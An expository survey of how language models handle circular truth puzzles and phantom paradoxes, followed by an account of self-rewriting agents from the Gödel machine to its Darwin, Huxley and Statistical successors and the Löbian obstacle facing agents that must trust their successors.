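The paradoxes of truth and knowledge are results about systems with fixed axioms and rules of inference. A language model has no such axioms and instead generates a likely continuation of whatever text it receives, so it will produce some answer to a question about the liar sentence. Researchers can measure how often that answer is right, and whether circular statements cause errors that equally hard non-circular statements do not.

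### Knights and knaves

Researchers usually test models with puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two islanders. Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave". Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight".

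Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is false, which is impossible for a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is true, which is impossible for a knave. So Oliver is a knight, and since he tells the truth, Jacob is a knave.

*Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) tested language models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Every model tested had significant difficulty. The weaker models made many kinds of error, while the better ones mostly made mistakes about what follows from a false statement. For example, if a knave says "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave", it follows only that at least one of the two claims is false.

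By 2026, researchers were also using the puzzles as training material, because a program can check the answers. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) treats each islander as a true-or-false variable and each remark as a constraint that a solver can test. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses a generator that guarantees every puzzle has exactly one solution.

Scores on these puzzles don't show whether circularity causes the wrong answers. The islanders all talk about one another, so every puzzle contains a circle, and a model may fail because of the circle or because of the number of speakers and the complexity of their remarks. Bae (2026) raises this objection in *When Self-Reference Fails to Close*, an April preprint, and tries to separate the two causes. Bae later replaced the preprint's main experiment with a better controlled one under the title *Phantom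 Paradoxes*.

### A circle with exactly one solution

Do models fail on self-reference itself, or on statements whose truth cannot be settled by following the references step by step? Take three statements:

- A: B is true.
- B: C is false.
- C: A is false and B is true.

To evaluate A we need the value of B, for B we need the value of C, and for C we need the values of A and B. We never reach a plain fact, so all three statements stay undefined in Kripke's least fixed point. But they are not paradoxical, and only one assignment of truth values fits them. A and B must have the same value, because A states only that B is true. C is true only if their values differ, so C is false, which makes B true, and therefore A true as well.

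A model that calls these statements inconsistent has reported a contradiction that does not exist, which Bae calls a phantom paradox. The main test uses 56 circular systems, each with one solution, and compares them with three kinds of control:

- A *grounded twin* replaces the references that close the circle with the values from the solution. In the example, A's reference to B could become the constant "true" and B's reference to C the constant "false". C can then be worked out from A and B, and every answer stays the same.
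- A *constraint twin* keeps the logic but drops all talk of statements being true or false, leaving ordinary conditions on the items.
- A *matched control* is a grounded item whose text the model finds about as improbable as the circular one. Models tend to do worse on unusual text, and circular statements are unusual.

The test used four open models: Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (11 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion). The prompt instructed them to use classical logic, consider every possible assignment and classify one item as true, false, underdetermined (if its value differs between solutions) or inconsistent (if there is no solution).

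Bae first noticed the effect in a small pilot. The plan for the confirmation study went into a timestamped archive on 9 October 2026, about nine minutes before the first model began to answer.

### Phantom paradoxes and ordinary mistakes

On average, the models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for their grounded twins. The difference was 36.4 points for constraint twins and 37.1 for matched controls. The averages hide large differences between models:

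| Model | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": grounded | "Inconsistent": constraint | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded | Correct: constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% | 30% |
| All four | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% | 18% |

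The grounded twins match the circular systems most closely in wording, but they are easier because the answer can be reached one step at a time. The constraint twins avoid this problem because their logic is exactly as hard as that of the circular systems. The models got only 18 percent of the constraint twins right, against 32 percent of the circular systems, so talk of truth and falsehood did not make the problems harder to solve, but it did change the models' mistakes. They mostly chose the wrong truth value or called the item underdetermined in the constraint version, and mostly reported a contradiction in the circular one.

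Those announcements don't seem to come from careful checking. Bae also gave each model eight sets of ordinary constraints that contradicted each other. Gemma and both Llamas never answered "inconsistent", and Qwen did so three times. Thirty-two responses are too few for a firm conclusion, but they fit the idea that the models associate circular talk about truth with paradox and answer accordingly. Such a shortcut is plausible, since McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that models' accuracy depends on how probable a task and its answer are.

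The matched controls are less informative for Qwen because only 26 of its 144 circular items in the wider test set had a suitable control under the matching rule, compared with at least 131 for each of the other models.

### Looking inside the models

Bae also checked whether the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text, showed signs of the unsettled circle. Using 128 arithmetic statements, Bae found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, then measured how far along it, toward the correct answer, the activations were at the end of each question. As Bae had predicted, they were further toward the correct answer for grounded twins than for circular systems in all four models. The average difference was 0.31 standard deviations.

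Other predictions failed. Bae expected the later layers to keep revising their state more for a circular system than for a grounded one, but found no clear difference. Bae also expected attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text, to spread more widely, but on average it was slightly narrower. Finally, Bae predicted that the correct value would be easier to read from constraint twins than from circular systems. The difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

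The last failure matters most for the explanation. It would be natural to suppose that a model answers "inconsistent" because it has not settled on a value internally. But the signal was about as weak for constraint twins, and they rarely drew that answer. Whatever produces phantom paradoxes, a missing value is not enough. (The value may also be present in a form that this method can't detect.)

The result on attention also weakens the April version's main finding, that attention spreads out when a model reads a paradox. That version compared 106 internal measures across 300 prompts. Paradoxical prompts differed from harmless self-reference, such as "This sentence has exactly eight words in it", in 281 of 397 comparisons, but from hard problems with a consistent answer in only 56. The twins are a better test because the April prompts differed in wording and often in length, either of which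 can affect such measures. However, the two versions measured attention slightly differently, so the later result does not strictly refute the earlier one.

A detector for unresolved circles also seems some time away. Bae trained a classifier on the internal readings of three models and tested it on the fourth. It separated circular from grounded items almost perfectly when the test model was Llama 3.3 or Qwen, but ranked them in almost exactly the reverse order when it was Gemma.

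### How far the result reaches

The study does not fully answer its question, because the statements in all 56 systems are both circular and impossible to settle step by step. It therefore cannot show which property matters. Separating the two properties requires statements that refer to themselves but can still be settled, such as "2 + 2 = 4, or this sentence is not true". Bae compared settled with unsettled self-reference, but in only 16 groups of sentences, and the unsettled false sentences also had contradictory content.

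There is some evidence that harmless self-reference can also be hard for language models. Thrush and colleagues reported in 2024 that models scored around 60 percent on a test of language that refers to itself, while people scored 89 to 93 percent.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. All four are small or mid-sized, and three belong to model families from 2024. The prompt called for a brief explanation of their reasoning, and they could generate at most 4,096 tokens (pieces of words). The strongest models of 2026 can use far more test-time compute. Qwen, the most accurate of the four, reported few phantom paradoxes, and the difference between its results on circular systems and on their constraint twins was small enough to be chance. That might mean the effect fades as models get better at logic. But Llama 3.3, the largest model and the second most accurate on circular systems,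 still answered "inconsistent" about half the time.

### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Nobody appears to have published a similarly controlled test of the strongest 2026 models on circular statements, so the evidence about these models is indirect. ParaSuite, a 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests whether models can identify and explain the contradictions in real paradoxes. A model could do well on this benchmark and still report contradictions in statements that have none.

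*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) comes closer to the second kind of error, though it does not use circular statements. It compares riddles that need an inventive answer with plain questions that contain no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8 percent of the riddles and 30.1 percent of the plain questions right, and GPT-5.4 got 91.1 and 43.5 percent. Opus used inventive reasoning on 78 percent of the plain questions, GPT-5.4 on 68 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3 percent. So two of these three models often misread a plain question as a familiar kind of puzzle. A phantom paradox could be the same mistake, with the liar paradox as the familiar puzzle, but that would need testing.

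Longer reasoning can also lead to the opposite error, in which a model treats a defective problem as sound. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of reasoning models that get stuck in loops, includes a puzzle in which twelve people make claims about which of them are lying. The model starts correctly, then repeatedly writes that "since this is a puzzle, it's more likely that I made a mistake".

The puzzle is defective because it has two consistent solutions. The last speaker, L, claims that at least eight people are lying. If L is telling the truth, the other statements imply that exactly eight people are lying. If L is lying, they imply that seven are. A model that treats every puzzle as having one solution has no good way to finish, and training on puzzles with a guaranteed solution would presumably strengthen that tendency.

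### A paradox in an answer and a paradox in a system

The AI company Opper gave six models the sentence "This statement is not true" and had them vote on whether it is true. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro voted no, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast voted yes. Each model voted once and had no third option, so the result is anecdotal. The reasoning for "no" is the first half of the liar argument, which concludes that the statement is not true. The four models that voted no stopped there, but that conclusion is the statement itself, so the second half of the argument leads back to "yes".

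A formal system has no such option. If its axioms and rules permit both halves of the liar argument, both conclusions are theorems, and in classical logic so is every other sentence, whether or not anyone asks about the liar. The only way to remove the contradiction is to change the system. Ford (2026) does this in *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* by dropping the assumption that every sentence is either true or false. Tarski's theorem does not apply to the resulting arithmetic, which can define truth for its whole language. A proof assistant has checked the construction.

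A language model can call the liar true in one reply and false in the next, and still add two and two correctly afterwards, because nothing in it derives every sentence from a contradiction. In the April version of Bae's study, between 36 and 63 percent of replies to paradoxical prompts contained both affirming and denying words, against 3 to 15 percent for control prompts. (This is a crude measure. A good explanation of the liar paradox has to consider both answers, so it could trigger the same check.)

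This tolerance comes without any guarantee about the answers. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, 81 got a different label, even though the model always picked its most probable next token. Tiny numerical differences had changed the reasoning. The overall gap between circular and grounded items remained, but a single verdict of "inconsistent" is weak evidence. An agent that acted on such verdicts would sometimes discard sound information.

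The model is also outside the circular systems. It only reads about A, B and C, which refer to one another. A program that refers to itself in the full formal sense can obtain and use a complete description of its own code, and Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that such programs exist. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds no evidence that current language models have this kind of complete access. Some models can monitor or predict parts of their own behavior, which the paper calls "quasi-introspection".

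## The Gödel machine and the self-rewriting agents that followed it

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that uses a complete description of its own code to work out what would happen if it replaced that code. The program rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the rewrite is worth making. The design has stayed theoretical because such proofs are very hard to find. Most later systems named after it test their rewrites instead.

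### The starting program and its axioms

A Gödel machine runs for a lifetime of T steps and receives rewards from its environment. Its utility at step t is the total reward it can expect from then on:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + ... + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at step t and E stands for the expected value. The designers can choose a different utility function if they can state it formally.

The starting software has two parts that share the machine's time. A problem solver interacts with the environment. It can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. Meanwhile a proof searcher looks for improvements, using a formal system whose axioms describe:

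- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
- the starting software, including the proof searcher;
- whatever the designers know about the environment, with the usual rules of probability;
- the rewards and costs, including the cost of time spent searching for proofs;
- the utility function.

The software can contain its own description because of Kleene's second recursion theorem.

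The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can change a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, deleting a line, or recording the current contents of part of the memory as a fact, so they can never introduce an invalid step. Self-reference causes a practical problem here rather than a paradox, because some memory contents, such as the pointer to the current instruction, change while the machine is reading them. A fixed routine therefore first checks whether a value will stay the same.

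Each small program can also write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*, into a reserved part of memory. The searcher is looking for a proof of the target theorem, which concerns some moment t₁ in the near future:

u(run switchprog at t₁) > u(do not run it at t₁).

If the last line of a proof has this form and t₁ has not yet passed, the machine waits until t₁ and then runs switchprog, which may overwrite all of the software.

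### Why a proved rewrite is the best available

A machine that took the first improvement it found might miss a much better one. The target theorem prevents this because a machine that does not switch keeps searching, so the value of not switching includes every rewrite it might find later.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and its problem solver earns 1 unit of reward per hour. A candidate rewrite would earn 2 units per hour but delete the proof searcher, so switching now is worth 2,000 units. If the searcher would find a rewrite that earns 5 units per hour after 100 hours, waiting is worth 100 + 4,500 = 4,600 units, and the target theorem is false. If finding it would take 900 hours instead, waiting is worth 900 + 500 = 1,400 units, and the theorem is true. A rewrite that earned 2 units per hour and left the searcher running at full speed would beat waiting in both cases.

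Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes this test globally optimal, meaning that running it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The rewrite is optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the present searcher, so it may be far from the best program the hardware could run. If the searcher is slow, a modest rewrite can be optimal because waiting for an alternative would gain little.

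The theorem assumes that the utility function can be formalized and that the axioms are consistent. Consistency is too weak an assumption because consistent axioms can still be false, as in the toy system with the axiom "3 is even". If an axiom wrongly stated that pulling a certain lever always yields a reward, the machine could use it to prove a target theorem and rewrite itself for the worse. The argument holds only if every target theorem the machine proves is true, which requires something closer to soundness.

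### Rewriting the proof searcher

A Gödel machine's axioms describe its proof searcher along with the rest of its software, so the machine can prove that a different searcher would be better and install it. It needs no separate system for improving the searcher. A proof that a rewrite raises utility takes into account all the later rewrites that the new software would make.

Schmidhuber considers this the main advantage over earlier optimal methods such as universal search, which cannot change their own outermost algorithm. Those methods are optimal only up to a constant factor, which he puts at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Unlike them, a Gödel machine can reduce this factor if it finds a proof.

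Some rewrites would be small, such as giving the problem solver a larger share of the machine's time, and others would be drastic. In an environment where the best policy is to press one button forever, the machine might delete its proof searcher to press faster. If it will run for 100 years, it might spend the first 10 building better hardware. It may even replace its utility function, but only if the change has higher utility under the old one.

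### Why useful rewrites are hard to prove

Some improvements have no proof, because Gödel's first theorem implies that the machine's axioms leave some true sentences unproved, and these can include target theorems. Turing's result about halting also rules out a general test for improvement, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue in their work on introspection. For example, an edit that runs some program Q to the end and then switches to a better method is an improvement only if Q halts. Löb's theorem may rule out other rewrites, because a machine that installs a new proof searcher has to trust the proofs the new searcher will produce.

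Many improvements remain provable in principle, such as Schmidhuber's example of making one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast. The machine only has to prove that making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility exactly, and installing the change takes negligible time compared with a long lifetime. Even so, the proof has to establish from axioms about single machine instructions that the new subroutine does the same job as the old one.

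Finding such a proof is the larger obstacle. The starting searcher favors short proof-writing programs, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length. With 50 possible instructions, there are 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, 20-instruction programs. A better searcher could reduce the search, but the machine has to find its first proof with the searcher it was given.

Nobody knows how to write the axioms for systems built on language models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to a programming agent. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how developers trained the underlying model.

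Schmidhuber is not troubled by these limits, because he thinks humans cannot do much either when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. That seems wrong, since programmers routinely keep changes that worked in tests without proving them useful. Most of the Gödel machine's successors do the same.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called the scaffold, that supplies instructions, tools and a procedure for tackling a task. The agent edits only the scaffold, and the model's weights never change.

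The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round of the search then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent's language model reads logs of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the resulting child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

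A child does not have to beat its parent to enter the archive. The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. Take an agent that solved 50 percent of its tasks and has four working children, and another that solved 20 percent and has none. Their weights are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and about 0.047 × 1 = 0.047. If the archive contains only these two, the weaker agent still becomes the parent about a third of the time.

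Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from Python software projects. The first agent solved 20.0 percent of the problems, and the best agent solved 50.0 percent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The system developed tools for viewing selected lines and replacing selected strings, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a problem and has a language model choose the best.

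The team also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These results fit the idea that agents got better at improving agents, but this accounts for the smaller part of the gain, since the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points when the first agent made every edit. The archive mattered more. A search that always edited the latest working agent made little progress, and the line of agents leading to the best one twice passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent.

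Some improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent 59.5 percent. But the best Polyglot agent, developed with o3-mini, beat the first agent by little more than one percentage point with either Claude model.

OpenAI, which published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, rated the benchmark flawed in September. The first and the best agent used the same model, so problems seen in training cannot by themselves explain the rise from 20 to 50 percent. But faulty tests make the scores less trustworthy,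 and a search guided by them may favor edits that suit their faults.

### Other self-rewriting coding agents

Several related systems differ mainly in how they search. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which always builds on its best version, raised its score from 17 to 53 percent on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools during a task.

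*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence that an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems usually show the agent one failed attempt. This one may also show it another agent's attempt at the same task, or attempts at two different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from an accident. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept frozen, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 percent, so a better program around a model can greatly improve what the model achieves. The same program scored 96.9 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

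### Valuing an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents partly by their own scores, but an agent that solves many tasks may be a poor starting point for further edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates a potential parent by its clade, the agent and all its descendants. This is closer to the original Gödel machine, whose target theorem defines a rewrite's value by everything that follows from it.

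As Liu and colleagues set out the method, the system adds up all the successes S and failures F in an agent's clade. It then draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F))

for each agent, and edits the agent with the highest number. The distribution centers near the clade's success rate and becomes narrower as results accumulate. The constant κ sets how much the draws vary, and so how often a less promising agent gets a chance.

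Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 20 of 80, while agent B solved 9 of 20 and its descendants solved 51 of 80. A scored higher than B, but A's clade succeeded in 32 of 100 attempts and B's in 60 of 100. With κ = 1, the draws average 33/102 ≈ 0.32 for A and 61/102 ≈ 0.60 for B, so the system almost always edits B.

The system also has to divide its effort between testing existing agents and creating new ones. It creates a new agent whenever Nᵅ is at least as large as the number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far and α is a constant between 0 and 1. If α were 0.5, an archive of 10 agents would grow only after 100 tests. The system chooses which agents to test based on their own results and ignores those of their descendants.

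The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7 percent of 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified. It used a different language model from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so comparing their scores does not show which search method is better.

### Scoring edits before running them

A newly proposed agent has no test results or descendants, so its Beta distribution is the same whatever the edit contains. This method therefore cannot tell a promising new edit from a useless one. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026), Darzi, Balija and He try to predict an edit's value from its text.

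They first tested 96 edits and fitted a linear formula to the results. The formula uses the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarize the text of the edit. At each of the next 24 steps, the language model proposed eight edits, and the system built and tested only the one with the highest predicted score. Every method had the same total number of test runs, and the final scores came from tasks that the search had not used. The table gives averages over twelve runs:

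| Method | Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Parent's success rate only | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Parent's rate and text of edit | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, using the text added 2.8 points over using the parent's success rate alone, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 5.0. The advantage over Huxley-Gödel selection was 1.9 points, but the interval ran from −0.9 to 4.7, so chance could explain it. The predictions correlated only weakly with measured success, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The method also spent well over half of its test runs on the 96 edits it needed to fit the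 formula, so it still required much of the testing.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine and its error budget

When a system tests many edits instead of proving that they help, a useless edit will sometimes pass by luck. If a system tries 40 useless edits and each independently has a 5 percent chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the total risk instead. The designers choose a budget δ for the chance of ever accepting a change that does not improve the system. Before the k-th test, the system sets aside an allowance αₖ, and it uses a test that a non-improving change passes with probability at most αₖ. One suitable choice is

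αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These allowances never add up to more than δ, however many tests the system runs. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is also at most δ. This holds even when earlier results influence which changes the system tries next, provided that each test uses evidence gathered after the system has settled on the change being tested.

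The table below shows the budget for δ = 5 percent. The last column uses a formula from the same work. It gives the number of randomly drawn tasks, attempted by both the old and the new version, that is enough to detect a real gain of 5 percentage points nine times out of ten.

| Test number | Allowance | Total so far | Tasks that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50% | 2.50% | about 9,500 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | about 11,000 |
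| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% | about 11,900 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 4.55% | about 14,700 |

Failed tests use up their allowance too, so later tests require stronger evidence. Other statistical tests may need fewer tasks, but confirming small gains takes many. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its agents on 60 tasks or fewer and its top performers on 200. Confirming a gain of 30 points, equal to its entire rise on SWE-bench, would take only about 260 tasks at the first test.

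Wu and colleagues simulated a program that repeatedly adjusts the precision of its numerical calculations. When the program accepted every change that looked good on eight quick comparisons, it accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. In a small trial with an image classifier, the full procedure accepted one update and rejected the next.

The guarantee is weaker than a target theorem. It covers only how the old and new versions compare on one stated measure, not what either would later discover. It also does not ensure that the system will find any improvement, since a system that rejects every change makes no false acceptances. Strict acceptance can also block exploration. The best Darwin agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a system that built only on confirmed improvements would have abandoned that line. Such a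 system could avoid this by exploring candidates freely and applying the strict test only to the one it intends to install.

### When self-modification ends the guarantee of learning

A change that improves a learner on the available data can also make it worse on other data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that accepts an edit only after proving that the edit raises utility, which depends on a finite amount of evidence.

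In their example, the agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes, using the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its utility. A polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any labels on 20 different numbers, including random ones. If utility is the fit to the training data, the agent can prove that each increase helps, until the fit is perfect but is no evidence of how well the agent will classify new numbers.

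Learning theorists measure this flexibility as capacity. One standard measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, the VC dimension is d + 1. If capacity is bounded, a learner given enough examples will, with high probability, choose a rule that does nearly as well as the best one in its class, whatever process produces the examples. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if a single bound covers all the rules its edits could ever make available.

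They propose accepting an edit only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a limit that depends on the number of training examples. An agent may still learn well after it loses the guarantee that holds for every source of data. Large neural networks, for example, can fit random labels, yet they often make good predictions from real data.

### What no self-rewriting can compute

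Self-rewriting also cannot take a program beyond the limits of computation. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) states this for agents with any set of resources, such as a database they can consult. If an agent revises itself by a computable process, any yes-or-no problem that a later version solves for all inputs was already solvable by some program with the same resources, because an ordinary program can simulate the entire sequence of revisions. No such agent can turn itself into a general solver of the halting problem. The result does not limit how much faster or more useful the agent can become.

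Lu also asks when an agent that has learned from a teacher can safely stop consulting it. Suppose the teacher sorts whole numbers by the rule "the last two binary digits differ". The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers no, yes and yes. The rule "the third digit from the right is 1" gives the same three answers but is wrong about 1, which is 001. If the agent knows that the answer is yes exactly when some fixed subset of the last three digits contains an odd number of 1s, asking about 3, 5 and 1 would be enough to identify the rule.

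With this knowledge, the agent can choose a sufficient set of questions. But no general method can produce such a set for every finite collection of candidate programs, even when there are only two. The two programs might agree on all inputs, and then a search for a disagreement would never end. An agent that replaces a trusted procedure with a faster one faces the same difficulty, because it may be unable to confirm that a perfect replacement is one.

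### What these agents can change

The systems differ most in which parts their own rewriting can reach:

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, including the proof searcher, axioms and utility function | The hardware, and the rule that the current axioms and utility function must justify each change |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's instructions, tools and procedures | The language model, the selection of parents, the archive rules and the benchmark |
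| Statistical Gödel Machine | The model, its training procedure or its task code | The evaluator, the access to test data, the acceptance test and the error budget |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | The scaffold and the strategy for rewriting it | The language model, the outermost rewriting code and the scoring |

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hierarchical Self-Improvement can also edit its strategy for choosing and revising agents. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) reports gains of 15 to 39 percentage points in four text-based game environments of moderate difficulty. Rewriting the scaffold brought no improvement in the much harder NetHack, where the frozen model made too little progress to provide useful feedback.

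Zhang, Yuan and Zhang classify almost all current systems as weak self-improvers, which get better at tasks within a fixed framework. A strong self-improver would also get better at improving itself, potentially without limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this in part, since its improved agents produced better successors than the first agent did, but people still supplied the benchmark and the search rules.

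These agents mostly develop new procedures by combining steps they already had. An agent can write itself a better editing tool or learn to compare several attempts, but the frozen model still supplies each inference. The Gödel machine could go further and adopt an axiom that its old axioms do not imply, provided it first proved from the old axioms that software using the new one would earn more reward.

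## Agents that must trust the proofs of their successors

A machine that replaces its own software has to show that whatever the new software decides will be acceptable. It cannot work out each decision in advance, because a machine able to do that would gain little from the replacement. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares discuss how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that it is difficult to write characters smarter than their author.

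Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple case in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Their draft, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents approve others in turn, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

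### Why the parent cannot approve the child

The parent and the child both reason in a formal system T, and the child performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. "Safe" can be any precise condition, such as achieving a stated goal. The parent has read the child's code. With □ for "T proves that", the parent would like to argue as follows about every action b that the child could take:

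1. If the child performs b, then □(b is safe). (from the child's code)
2. □(b is safe) → b is safe. (whatever the child proves is true)
3. If the child performs b, then b is safe. (from 1 and 2)

The parent needs line 3 before it can build the child. It can prove line 1 without knowing which actions the child will choose, but line 2 is a claim about the reliability of T. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for a particular action only if T proves that the action is safe.

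Suppose the child controls two levers, one that drains a tank and one that floods the building. If T proved line 2 for both levers, it would also prove that flooding the building is safe. The child could then find that proof and pull the second lever. The parent can prove line 2 for the first lever by proving that draining the tank is safe, but then it has done the child's work itself.

This is the Löbian obstacle. A person who believes that T is sound can accept all three lines and approve the child, but the parent, reasoning in T, cannot repeat this argument.

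Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that a more modest standard does not help. Their agent has a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if given a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the agent could assume that everything its successor proves in the same system is true, it could prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default. The default would then be the worst possible policy, whichever default the designers had chosen.

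### Machines that cannot act on a proof that a proof exists

The same gap can stop a machine that builds no successor. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine M that may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. He describes four situations in which M seems entitled to act but cannot:

- M has an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports a proof of A. M now knows that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.
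- M finds a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long to write out.
- A has the form "B(n) for every number n". M has proved that each case B(n) is provable, but it cannot prove the general statement.
- M has proved "A is true or A is provable", but neither half separately.

The designers can fix the cases of the assistant and the very long proof by letting M act on a proof that A is provable. This does not fix the other two cases, because M has not proved that the general statement is provable, or that A is provable.

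Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some system could always infer "every case is true" from "every case is provable". Weaver shows that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can. Let B(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in the system". If n encodes no such proof, the system can verify this by calculation, so B(n) is provable. If n does encode one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including B(n). This argument can be formalized in the system, so the system proves that every B(n) is provable. If it could then infer that every B(n) is true, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system.

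### Children that reason in weaker systems

Ahrenbach drops positive introspection for knowledge and belief, but the parent cannot escape Löb's theorem this way, because provability in T has that property regardless of what the designers want.

The parent can instead use a stronger system than the child. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₇ can approve a child that reasons in T₆, since T₇ contains line 2 for everything T₆ proves. The child can approve a grandchild that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀ and cannot approve another successor by this argument.

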